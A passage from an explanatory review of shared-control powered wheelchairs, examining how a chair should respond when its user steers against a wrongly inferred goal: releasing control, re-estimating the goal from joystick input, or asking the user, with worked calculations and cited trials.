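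The benefit was larger on the balancing robot than on the car, perhaps because the participants had more experience with cars. Experienced wheelchair users might also gain less than new ones.

Minimal intervention rules out conflicts over the goal, but the user and the controller can still conflict over safety. The controller predicts the machine's path by assuming that the user will keep giving nearly the same command. Broad and colleagues acknowledge that it will therefore sometimes reject a command that the user would have changed in time to stay safe. This could happen regularly to a wheelchair user who heads for a door frame and always turns at the last moment.

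The most recent evidence from a real wheelchair is in *A Minimal, Deterministic Approach to Shared Control for Safe Powered Wheelchair Driving* (Loke, Goh and colleagues, 2026). Their software, REACT, runs on a chair fitted with LUCI, which divides the space around the chair into eight zones and limits the speed in each. When LUCI would slow the chair substantially, REACT scores 21 headings up to 60 degrees either side of the user's by how fast the chair could safely go and how close each heading is to the user's. The weights favour safety, and the researchers note that this can redirect the chair quite aggressively. The chair can therefore turn well away from where the user is pointing the stick, even though REACT isn't steering towards any particular destination.

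With either kind of assistance, the chair's command generally differed more from the user's than it did without assistance. Loke and colleagues found that users still often considered these changes helpful. But a controller of this kind can't take a tired user to the bedroom, and it leaves all the steering to someone who can't steer down a long corridor.

### Whether the user can manage alone

The main argument for giving control back is that when the user and the wheelchair disagree about the destination, the user is right by definition. Nguyen and colleagues designed their system to keep the user as the final decision-maker.

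That argument is weaker when the dispute is about a hazard, which the user may not have seen. It also does nothing for a user who can't drive unaided. The REACT trial gives an idea of how much this varies. Four people with disabilities drove the chair in a busy hospital, doing tasks such as passing through doorways, reversing into a tight space and using a ramp. Three of them completed enough sessions for the researchers to total their safety incidents, which were collisions, drop-offs and emergency stops by the experimenters:

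| User | Controls | No assistance | LUCI | LUCI and REACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 65 with ALS, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles | Joystick | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Man of 64 with a spinal cord injury | Sip-and-puff straw | 16 | 9 | 3 |
| Man of 29 with cerebral palsy and impaired vision and hearing | Joystick | 33 | 4 | 7 |

The first man would lose almost nothing if everything were switched off. The youngest would have about eight times as many incidents as with LUCI alone. He had slightly fewer incidents with LUCI alone than with REACT added, so he could probably do without the steering help at little risk as long as the speed limits stayed on. The numbers are small, and none of the incidents involved a wrong goal, but the results suggest that the right way to give back control depends on the person. A clinician could choose it from a record of how the user drives without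 help.

Xi and Shino note that people with severe impairments have most trouble where they need precise control, such as near an obstacle or when turning in a corridor. A wrong goal is also likely to become apparent there, as the chair turns towards the wrong door, so the chair may return control just when the user is least able to use it.

If the user can't take over, the chair could stop. LUCI, for example, stops the chair if its protection system develops a fault, and the user can then choose to continue without that system, according to Mobility Management. But stopping is a poor choice in the middle of a road, and a chair that stopped at every false alarm would soon be intolerable.

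### When assistance returns

Commercial and research chairs mostly bring assistance back after a fixed time or at the press of a button. LUCI's protection returns after 20 seconds. Loke and colleagues let each user choose whether a button switched REACT on or off until the next press, or switched it off for 30 seconds. With either option, users could turn off REACT's steering and keep LUCI's speed limits. Pressing LUCI's own button turned off both.

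A fixed time suits some drivers better than others. In 20 seconds without protection, someone driving at 0.6 metres per second covers 12 metres. The wheelchair users in Gillham and colleagues' study drove at under 0.2 metres per second. At that pace, a driver covers about 3.5 metres and may still be pushing through a door when the protection returns.

The chair can turn collision avoidance back on after a fixed delay because the next obstacle is usually a new one. If it turns goal-seeking back on the same way, it steers towards the same wrong goal again. It could instead keep a separate flag for each goal the user has rejected, which blocks help towards that goal until the user asks to go there or finishes the trip. Help towards other places could resume before then.

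Two theoretical papers from August 2026 address the return of control as a separate problem. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), the person can take control without the machine's agreement, but the machine can regain it only if both agree. This is a good rule for a wheelchair, which would offer help and wait for the user to accept. In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) calculate the best times to switch, allowing for the chance that the person will override the machine. They assume that the person and machine have the same interests. This is false when their goals conflict, because the computer's calculation then penalizes failing to reach a place the user doesn't want to go. They checked the method only on simple mathematical systems.

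Asking the user to agree each time also has drawbacks. The review *Recent trends in assistive technology for mobility* warns that changing modes by hand takes substantial mental effort and can be tiring, while fixed automatic rules may not suit the individual. Some users can't reach a button, so Loke and colleagues connected large switches that they could place wherever the person could press them.

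The assistance needs to fade back in gradually, just as it needs to fade out gradually. In the example, if it suddenly came back at half weight, a user driving straight with the stick centred would find the chair turning right at 0.3 radians per second. An ordinary joystick would give them no warning they could feel.

The user therefore needs to know when the chair has stopped helping and when it is about to start again. LUCI shows a blinking blue light while its protection is off. Loke and colleagues mounted a tablet on the chair that shows whether REACT is on and which way it is steering. Neither would be much help to the man with impaired vision in their trial, and his impaired hearing could rule out a tone as well. He might feel vibration, but Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier trial of a vibrating armband in which the participant found sustained vibration uncomfortable. A short pulse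 at each change would probably be better.

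## Finding the right goal by re-estimating it or asking the user

Once the chair has released control, it no longer pulls the wrong way, but the user has no help reaching their actual goal. To help again, the chair has to identify that goal, either by re-estimating it from the joystick input or by asking the user.

### Opposing input as evidence

Re-estimation treats the user's push as evidence about the destination and updates the probability of each goal with Bayes' rule. With two goals, the update is easiest to follow in odds, the probability of the first goal divided by the probability of the second. Each joystick reading multiplies the odds by how much more likely that reading is if the user is heading for the first goal than if they are heading for the second.

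Suppose a chair is driving to the kitchen while its user wants the desk, and every joystick reading favours the desk by 3 to 1. If the kitchen's estimated probability starts at 99%, its odds are 99 to 1. The readings reduce these odds to 33, 11, 3.7, 1.2 and 0.4, so the desk becomes more likely than the kitchen at the fifth reading. If the probability starts at 99.9999%, this takes 13 readings.

A chair drives in much the same way whether it gives a goal 99% or 99.9999% probability, so the user can't tell which it is. Starting from even odds, thirteen joystick readings that each favour the kitchen 3 to 1 are enough to reach the higher figure, and the user then needs about as many in the other direction to undo them. So the longer the chair has been right, the longer it takes to detect that the user has changed their mind.

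This follows from an assumption, shared by many of these systems, that the user's goal stays fixed for the whole task. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), the robot-arm work on which the SmartWheeler's software builds, makes this assumption. If it were true, it would be right to give old readings their full weight. But a wheelchair user's goal can change, for example when they remember on the way to the kitchen that their glasses are on the desk.

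The simplest way to limit the damage is to cap the belief in any one goal. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, the September 2026 robot-arm study, caps it at 95% to keep the robot from becoming overconfident. At 95% the odds for the kitchen are 19 to 1, so the desk takes the lead after three readings, however long the user had been driving to the kitchen.

The arm in that study also assists only when the belief in a goal is above 80%. On a wheelchair, the two rules together would briefly give the user unassisted control during a change of goal, without a separate conflict detector. The first opposing reading lowers the belief in the kitchen from 95% to 86%. The second lowers it to 68%, and the chair stops helping. The third puts the desk ahead at 59%, and the fourth raises the belief in the desk to 81%, so the chair starts to help towards it.

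The cap also makes mistakes more likely, because three stray readings can now override the evidence from ten metres of steady driving. It helps less when there are more possible goals. If the remaining 5% is split evenly among four other goals, the odds against the desk are 76 to 1, and switching to it takes four readings.

Another remedy is to forget old input gradually, as Fisac and colleagues' flying robot does. If the weight of past evidence shrinks by 10% at each new reading, the desk takes the lead after four readings if the wrong goal started at 99% probability, and after eight if it started at 99.9999%. But belief in the right goal would also fade when a contented user lets the chair drive. At ten readings a second, two seconds without input would reduce a belief of 99.998% to about 79%, just under the arm's threshold for helping. The software should therefore forget only when new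 input arrives.

In a variant, the software moves 1% of each goal's probability to the other goal after each reading, to allow for a user who has just changed their mind. The belief in either goal then settles at no more than about 99%, much as it would with a cap.

The most drastic remedy is to remove the goal the user has rejected. If the belief is 99% for the kitchen, 0.7% for the desk and 0.3% for the bed, removing the kitchen leaves the desk at 70% and the bed at 30%. The chair stops pursuing the kitchen at once, but the 70% is based on almost no evidence, and if the user wants to go to the balcony, which isn't among the candidates, both remaining goals are wrong. A false alarm does more harm with this remedy than with any other, because it removes the correct goal.

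| Method | Readings to change the leading goal from 99% | From 99.9999% | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayes' rule | 5 | 13 | Late changes of mind take too long |
| Belief capped at 95% | 3 | 3 | A few stray readings change the goal |
| Past evidence shrinks by 10% per reading | 4 | 8 | The belief fades while the user rests |
| 1% chance of a change of mind per reading | 4 | 5 | Much as with the cap |
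| Rejected goal struck out | None, once the chair has detected a conflict | None | A false alarm removes the right goal |

These calculations assume an idealised user, and no wheelchair study seems to have compared the methods. The cap looks like the best starting point because the delay doesn't depend on how long the user had been driving. Ruling out a goal makes more sense after the user has said no to it than after a push on the joystick, which can mean many other things.

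### Two ways to misread the joystick

The example treats each joystick reading as independent evidence, but successive readings are not independent. If the user holds the stick left for one second, a chair that reads it ten times a second counts that one decision ten times. If each reading favors a goal by 3 to 1, the ten together multiply its odds by 59,049. At 50 readings a second, a half-second spasm is enough to overturn a 99.9999% belief in another goal.

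*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* multiplies the probabilities of successive inputs in this way, and so does the SmartWheeler's software. This error lets a twitch change the goal, and it also makes a chair assign the kitchen a probability close to 1 after a second or two of ordinary driving.

*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* averages the user's input over one second. This removes jitter, but the software still updates the belief at every time step, and successive averages share most of their data. A more direct correction is to weaken each reading so that one second of readings together counts as one full-strength reading. At ten readings a second, each would then favour the desk by only about 1.12 to 1, the tenth root of 3.

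With that correction, the counts in the table become seconds. Under plain Bayes' rule, overturning a belief of 99.9999% takes 13 seconds of opposition from the joystick, and a chair moving at 0.3 metres per second would cover almost four metres in that time. With the cap, it takes three seconds. The rate of one independent decision per second is a guess, so a designer would have to measure how long real users hold a push.

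The other mistake is to assume that a push against the chair simply points toward the goal. The 2017 robot-arm work assumes that users choose their input based only on their position and goal, not on what the robot is doing. That is reasonable for someone driving without assistance, but a user who pushes against the chair is correcting it, so their input also depends on what the chair is doing.

In the earlier example, the computer commands a right turn of 0.6 radians per second and each side has half the control. A user who wants to reach the desk straight ahead has to hold the stick at 0.6 left to cancel the turn. Software that assumes the stick points toward the goal will infer a goal on the left, perhaps the bedroom, and replace one wrong goal with another.

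The software can allow for this by calculating what the stick should read for each goal, given the computer's pull. It would calculate 0.6 left for the desk, and the stick's limit for a bedroom that calls for a left turn of 0.4, so a reading of 0.6 left fits the desk. But some users don't compensate and just point the stick at the desk, which leaves it centred. The same software would interpret a centred stick as an attempt to turn right at 0.3, which counts in favour of the kitchen. To interpret the stick correctly, the software would need information about whether the user compensates.

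In the 2017 work, the robot infers the goal only from the user's inputs, so its own motion can't confirm its guess. However, those inputs still include the user's corrections.

For these reasons, the chair should release control before re-estimating the goal. Once it stops pulling, the user no longer has anything to correct, and the joystick again shows where they want to go. Until then, the user's push is better evidence against the current goal than for any particular alternative. When the user opposes the chair, the software could lower its belief in the kitchen, keep the relative probabilities of the desk and the bedroom unchanged, and use the first second or two of unassisted driving to choose between them.

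### Steering a nearby target instead of choosing a destination

A chair that has no list of destinations can't choose the wrong one from it. Jiang, Warnell and Stone (2021), in *Goal Blending for Responsive Shared Autonomy in a Navigating Vehicle*, describe such a chair. Its software turns the user's steering into a target two metres away and drives there by itself, repeating these steps as it goes:

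1. It adds the user's steering to the direction of the target and subtracts however far the chair has already turned. The target therefore keeps its direction in the room while the chair turns to face it.
2. It places the target two metres away in that direction and averages its position over the last second.
3. If obstacles are close to the target, it slides the target to a clearer spot nearby. The slide combines the way the user has been moving the target with a slightly stronger push away from the obstacles.
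4. A path planner drives the chair to the adjusted target. The user's command never goes to the motors directly.

If the user holds the stick for one second to command a left turn of 0.5 radians per second, the target swings 29 degrees and ends up nearly a metre to the left. The user can then let go, and the chair will finish the turn.

In ordinary blending, the user's and the computer's commands are combined to drive the wheels. A safety rule reduces the weight of any user command it rates as unsafe, so the user loses influence just when they need it. Here, a steering command always moves the target, and the computer controls only how the wheelchair gets there safely.

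Jiang and colleagues tested this in a simulator with 20 students, 15 men and 5 women aged 20 to 35, none of whom had used the system before. They compared it with policy blending, which weighted the two commands by safety, smoothness and directness, as Urdiales and colleagues' chair does. Each person drove both systems with a gamepad after about a minute of practice on each, and half started with one system and half with the other. One scene was a plain doorway, and the other had two people standing near the door.

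The researchers marked a path on the floor with dots and asked participants to follow it closely. The software had no information about this path, so the path could stand in for the user's intention. The researchers measured responsiveness by the Hausdorff distance, which is how far the driven path lay from the drawn path at its furthest point. A smaller distance means a more responsive chair.

In the plain doorway the two systems performed about equally well. In the cluttered one, participants stayed significantly closer to the drawn path with the nearby target, spent less of the trip steering and finished sooner (p ≤ 0.05). With policy blending, almost everyone failed to get through the door at the first attempt, because the software judged their right turn in front of the doorway to be unsafe and effectively discarded it. They backed up 2.29 times on average, against 0.12 times with the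 nearby target. (Neither average can come from 20 whole-number counts. Both fit 17 people, so a few drives may be missing.)

Everyone who backed up with the nearby target had first used policy blending and failed in that doorway. They told the researchers they had intervened early to avoid a failure they expected. Users can therefore give opposing input because they remember another system's mistakes.

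The study shows that users can keep control near obstacles, but it doesn't test recovery from a wrong destination, because neither system had a destination. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that users still have to steer fairly often, and suspect that a target further away would reduce the work but make the chair less responsive. A person who can't steer down a long corridor gains little from a target two metres ahead. The design could still serve well as a fallback after a goal conflict. The chair could switch to nearby targets instead of withdrawing all its help, and go back to a distant goal once it has found the right one.

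### Learning a place that is missing from the list

If no listed goal explains the user's input, re-estimation can't find the right goal until it is added to the list. After the wheelchair returns control, the user's own driving shows where the missing goal is. Zurek and colleagues use this idea in CASA, the method that returns control when β is low for every known goal. The robot then asks for demonstrations, learns a cost function from them and adds it to its list.

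The 11 participants gave five demonstrations of each new task on the simulated arm. Reaching the new place then took less effort with CASA than with no assistance, but the movement wasn't more accurate or efficient. The benefit was larger for pouring, where both effort (p < 0.0001) and efficiency (p = 0.0054) improved. After learning, CASA was also the only method that participants rated well on these two tasks. Driving to a new spot on a map is closer to reaching, the easier skill, where CASA helped less.

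A wheelchair has less to learn than a robot arm. If the map is good, the chair needs only the position and heading at which the user stopped, and the planner can plan the route there. A single stop is weak evidence of a goal, because people also stop to talk or to let someone pass. The software could wait until the user has stopped within half a metre of the same spot three times, or ask once whether to remember it. It should learn only from driving without goal assistance, or it will record places the assistance steered the chair to.

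*Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* instead uses a large language model to propose the goals. The model receives a scene description and a history of the goals the user has completed or rejected, so rejections help it propose better ones. The software collects many proposals and stops when it estimates a 95% chance that the next one would repeat a goal it already has. After 20 proposals, for example, it stops if only one goal has appeared exactly once. Goals that the model proposes more often start with a higher belief.

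The software also tests whether the user's goal is missing from its candidates. If the user's input points more than 90 degrees away from the motion towards every candidate, the software picks none of them and gives the user full control. This test would rarely work on a wheelchair. With one door on the left and another on the right, almost any forward push is within 90 degrees of the direction to one of them.

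The arm also saves the path the user steered and uses it to write a program that helps with that task next time. Twelve people repeated a set of unfamiliar tasks three times. In the first round they did all the steering, and by the third every attempt succeeded within the 90-second limit. Participants repeated the tasks only with this system, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Direct control was about as successful and as fast, and the assistance mainly reduced the time people spent using the joystick. Eleven of the 12 preferred the assistance.

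Every place the chair learns makes the others harder to tell apart. If a flat has four goals, each may lie in a different direction, but with fifteen, several will be behind the same door. The software should therefore drop places the user no longer visits.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Asking the user can identify the right goal in a few seconds, even if the joystick input never would, but it interrupts their driving. A simple rule is for the wheelchair to ask if the probability that its goal is wrong, multiplied by the penalty for being wrong, exceeds the penalty for asking.

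Suppose there is a 30% chance that the chair has the wrong goal. Driving three metres the wrong way at 0.3 metres per second and coming back takes 20 seconds, so the expected loss is 0.3 × 20 = 6 seconds. If hearing and answering a question takes 4 seconds, the chair should ask, as it should whenever the chance of being wrong is above 20%.

In the illustrative figures given earlier, only 16% of a detector's alarms were right. The expected loss is then 3.2 seconds, so the chair shouldn't ask after just one alarm. When two independent checks agreed, 62% of alarms were right, which raises the expected loss to 12.4 seconds. The threshold for asking also depends on how long the person takes to answer. If they need 15 seconds, a question is worthwhile only when the chance of a wrong goal is above 75%.

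The rule assumes that the chair interprets the answer correctly. If it gets one answer in ten wrong, asking saves 0.3 × 0.9 × 20 = 5.4 seconds on average but loses 0.7 × 0.1 × 20 = 1.4 seconds by turning the chair away from a correct goal. The net saving is 4 seconds, which is as long as the question takes, so asking has no benefit at this error rate.

Seconds are also a crude measure, because being driven into the wrong room may frighten or humiliate someone, and so may being asked a question every few minutes. The 2017 robot-arm work cites earlier findings that people get frustrated when a machine treats them as a source of answers to consult at will. Its own software never asks, on the argument that users give input all the time anyway, so the robot can learn what it needs without asking. This holds for a user who is steering, but not for one who has let go of the stick or is too tired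 to keep pushing it.

*A Shared Autonomy Approach for Wheelchair Navigation Based on Learned User Preferences* (Chang, Kutbi and colleagues, 2017) describes a wheelchair that sometimes asks its user to choose the path. The user says "attention" and names a destination, such as the kitchen. The chair plans several paths there and scores them with a model trained on that user's earlier choices. The score reflects length, narrow passages, turning, and distance from obstacles and people. If the top two scores are within 0.2 of each other, a tablet shows the paths in different colours and the user chooses one by saying its colour. Otherwise the chair takes the highest-scoring path.

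Two people trained and tested the system in a simulator, with maps of furnished rooms. Across conditions, the chair asked the user in about 2% to 12% of cases and chose a path the user didn't prefer in about 1% to 14%. When it made every decision itself, it was right 85 to 90% of the time, and its accuracy rose quickly as it passed the hardest choices to the user. But in the condition where it asked most often, it still chose wrongly without asking in 12% of cases, so an option could score clearly highest and still be wrong. Each test used only about a dozen scenarios. The same two people then used the real chair in a studio flat, and the researchers describe those results as preliminary.

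The chair asks about the route, because the user has already named the destination. Applying its rule to destinations would also introduce a flaw, since the chair would ask when two options are about equally likely, regardless of how much time a mistake would waste. If two neighbouring desks each have a belief of 50% but a mistake wastes only 3 seconds, the expected loss is 1.5 seconds and the question isn't worth asking. If the belief is 80% for the kitchen and 20% for a bathroom at the other end of the flat, and a mistake wastes 40 seconds, the expected loss is 8 seconds and the chair should ask, even though the kitchen is much more likely.

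### Explaining before asking

In some conflicts, the user needs an explanation more than a question. Some SmartWheeler users asked for explanations, and Ghorbel and colleagues proposed providing them as future work.

Blind people who tested a navigation robot behaved similarly. *Beyond Omakase* (2025) describes a robot with one mode in which it makes the decisions, one for getting information ("Monitor") and one for giving it commands ("Boss"). When participants left the first mode, they mostly switched to Monitor. They did so in 89% of changes when people standing still blocked the way, 76% when passers-by crossed it, and 93% when there was a queue. They wanted to know why the robot had stopped, and asked things like "Is this a line?" A wheelchair user who pushes against a stopped chair may also want to know why it stopped.

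An announcement such as "heading for the kitchen" might take one second and needs no reply if it is right. If the chair is wrong 30% of the time and a correction takes 4 seconds, announcing takes 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 4 seconds for asking every time. The saving depends on treating silence as agreement, which is dangerous with users who can't easily object.

The chair could also show its goal by the way it moves. The robot arm in *Legible Shared Autonomy* chooses motions that approach the inferred goal and also make clear which goal it is. If a tissue and a cup lie in the same direction and the inferred goal is the tissue, the arm moves in a way that would only make sense for reaching the tissue. In the earlier example of two doors 1.5 metres apart, the directions to them differ by only 14 degrees from six metres away. Steering an extra 11 degrees away from the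 second door would put the chair's heading 25 degrees from it. In a narrow corridor the chair would have no room to do this, and some users would think the detour was a mistake.

*SAATT Nav* (2026) applies the same concern to wheelchairs, arguing that a chair could earn more trust by making its navigation decisions transparent. But its hypotheses about intent concern the people around the chair, not the person sitting in it.

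### What to ask, and through which channel

The chair can ask about one goal at a time or offer several at once. "Are you going to the kitchen?" needs only a yes or no, which almost any device can signal. If the chair's estimate is 50% for the kitchen, 30% for the desk and 20% for the bed, asking about them in that order takes 1.5 questions on average, provided the goal is one of the three. Offering all three at once takes a single question, but the user has to remember or read the options. The list also needs a "somewhere else" option, or users with an unlisted goal will have to pick a wrong one.

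The chair can ask "Shall I stop helping?" without relying on its list of goals. This question is useful when β is low for every goal, because any place the chair named would probably be wrong. The answer doesn't tell the chair where to go, so the question works best when the user can drive the rest of the way.

Most recent work on clarifying questions involves robots that fetch and carry. *Take That for Me* (2025) handles instructions such as "take that", where the object may be out of the robot's view. The robot first tries to work out what "that" refers to, and a language model writes a question only if this fails. The paper builds on CLARA, an earlier method that sorts commands into clear ones and ambiguous or impossible ones. A wheelchair would benefit from separating ambiguous commands from impossible ones, because it should ask the user to choose when a joystick push fits several places,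 and offer to stop helping when the push fits none.

*VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) comes closest to a wheelchair user's situation, with a voice-controlled robot arm mounted on a wheelchair. A language model turns the spoken request into a form with fields such as the object and where to bring it, and fixed rules check the form before the arm moves. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the system asks the user. For example, it responds to "Bring that" by asking the user to name the object. The arm should not act on a remark to a caregiver.

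The first author spoke 60 test phrases, 20 of them ambiguous or not meant for the robot, and the system handled 55 correctly. The error rate was 8% under these favourable conditions, close to the 10% at which the question in the earlier example is no longer worth asking. A study with wheelchair users is awaiting ethics approval.

An on-device detector listens continuously for "stop" and halts the arm without using the language model or the network. It worked in all 20 trials, with a median delay of 210 milliseconds after the word ended. A wheelchair moving at 0.6 metres per second would roll about 13 centimetres in that time. Any chair that asks questions needs a similar stop command, so that a user can stop it without first answering.

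All of these systems start from a spoken request. No published study seems to have tested a wheelchair that asks a question because its user, who hasn't spoken yet, is steering against it.

The best way for the user to answer depends on the person and the place. Speech leaves the hands free, but it fails in a noisy corridor and for people whose speech the software can't recognise. A screen shows several places at once but takes the user's eyes off the route. The joystick is always within reach, but if pushing left means yes, the chair has to stop first, or the answer will register as steering. Switches and buttons avoid this problem for people who can reach them. *Robot Trajectron V2* points out that for some users, such as people who control a robot through a brain implant, stating a goal explicitly can be difficult or impossible.

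### When no answer comes

A chair moving at 0.3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres during a four-second question, possibly towards the wrong door. It should therefore suspend goal-seeking before asking the user, but keep collision avoidance on.

A user may not answer because they didn't hear the question, are watching a doorway or can't respond in time. One of the care-home residents in Viswanathan and colleagues' study often fell asleep while the chair was driving. If the chair treats silence as a yes, it resumes the disputed goal with no evidence that the user wants to go there.

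The user's joystick input is a better guide. If they keep steering, the chair can treat that as their answer and continue to re-estimate the goal from it. If the stick is centred, the chair should stop as soon as it is clear of doors and traffic, and then wait. Repeating the question straight away interrupts the user again without making an answer much more likely. Questions are probably the wrong method for a user who has ignored three of them, so the software can raise the penalty it assigns to asking.

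### What each response demands of the user

| Response | What the user has to do | Who will find it hard | What a mistake looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Drive without goal assistance until it returns | People who can't steer accurately or for long | The user loses help they wanted |
| Re-estimation | Steer clearly towards the goal for a few seconds | People with tremor or weak input, and those who have stopped resisting | The chair turns towards another wrong place |
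| Asking | Notice a question, understand it and answer while driving | People with impaired hearing, speech or cognition | An unnecessary interruption, or a wrong answer that the chair treats as certain |

Releasing control to the user requires the most physical work from them. Xu and colleagues concluded that shared control on the CoNav Chair substantially reduced the driver's burden compared with manual driving, and releasing control brings some of that burden back. Re-estimating the goal requires little beyond what the user is already doing, but it depends on the quality of their steering and can fail without anyone noticing. Asking the user takes almost no strength on their part, and only asking can confirm that the chair had the right goal all along.

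The responses also work better in sequence than as alternatives. The chair can partly release control at the first suspicion of a wrong goal, because this is easy to reverse. Doing so makes the joystick easier to interpret, so a second or two of re-estimation may be enough to find the right goal. If several goals are still likely and a mistake would be serious, the chair can ask the user, and by then its estimate of which places to name will be better.

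How long each stage should last depends on the person. In Loke and colleagues' hospital trial, the man with ALS drove almost as safely without assistance as with it, so the chair could give him control and let him keep it. The man who steered with a sip-and-puff straw needed more help. The software can infer little about his goal from the straw's signals, but he could use the straw to answer yes or no. The youngest man, who had the most trouble unaided, might miss a question shown on a screen or spoken aloud. His chair would have to rely mostly on re-estimating his goal at low speed. It could perhaps ask questions with a pulse of vibration and let him answer with a large switch.
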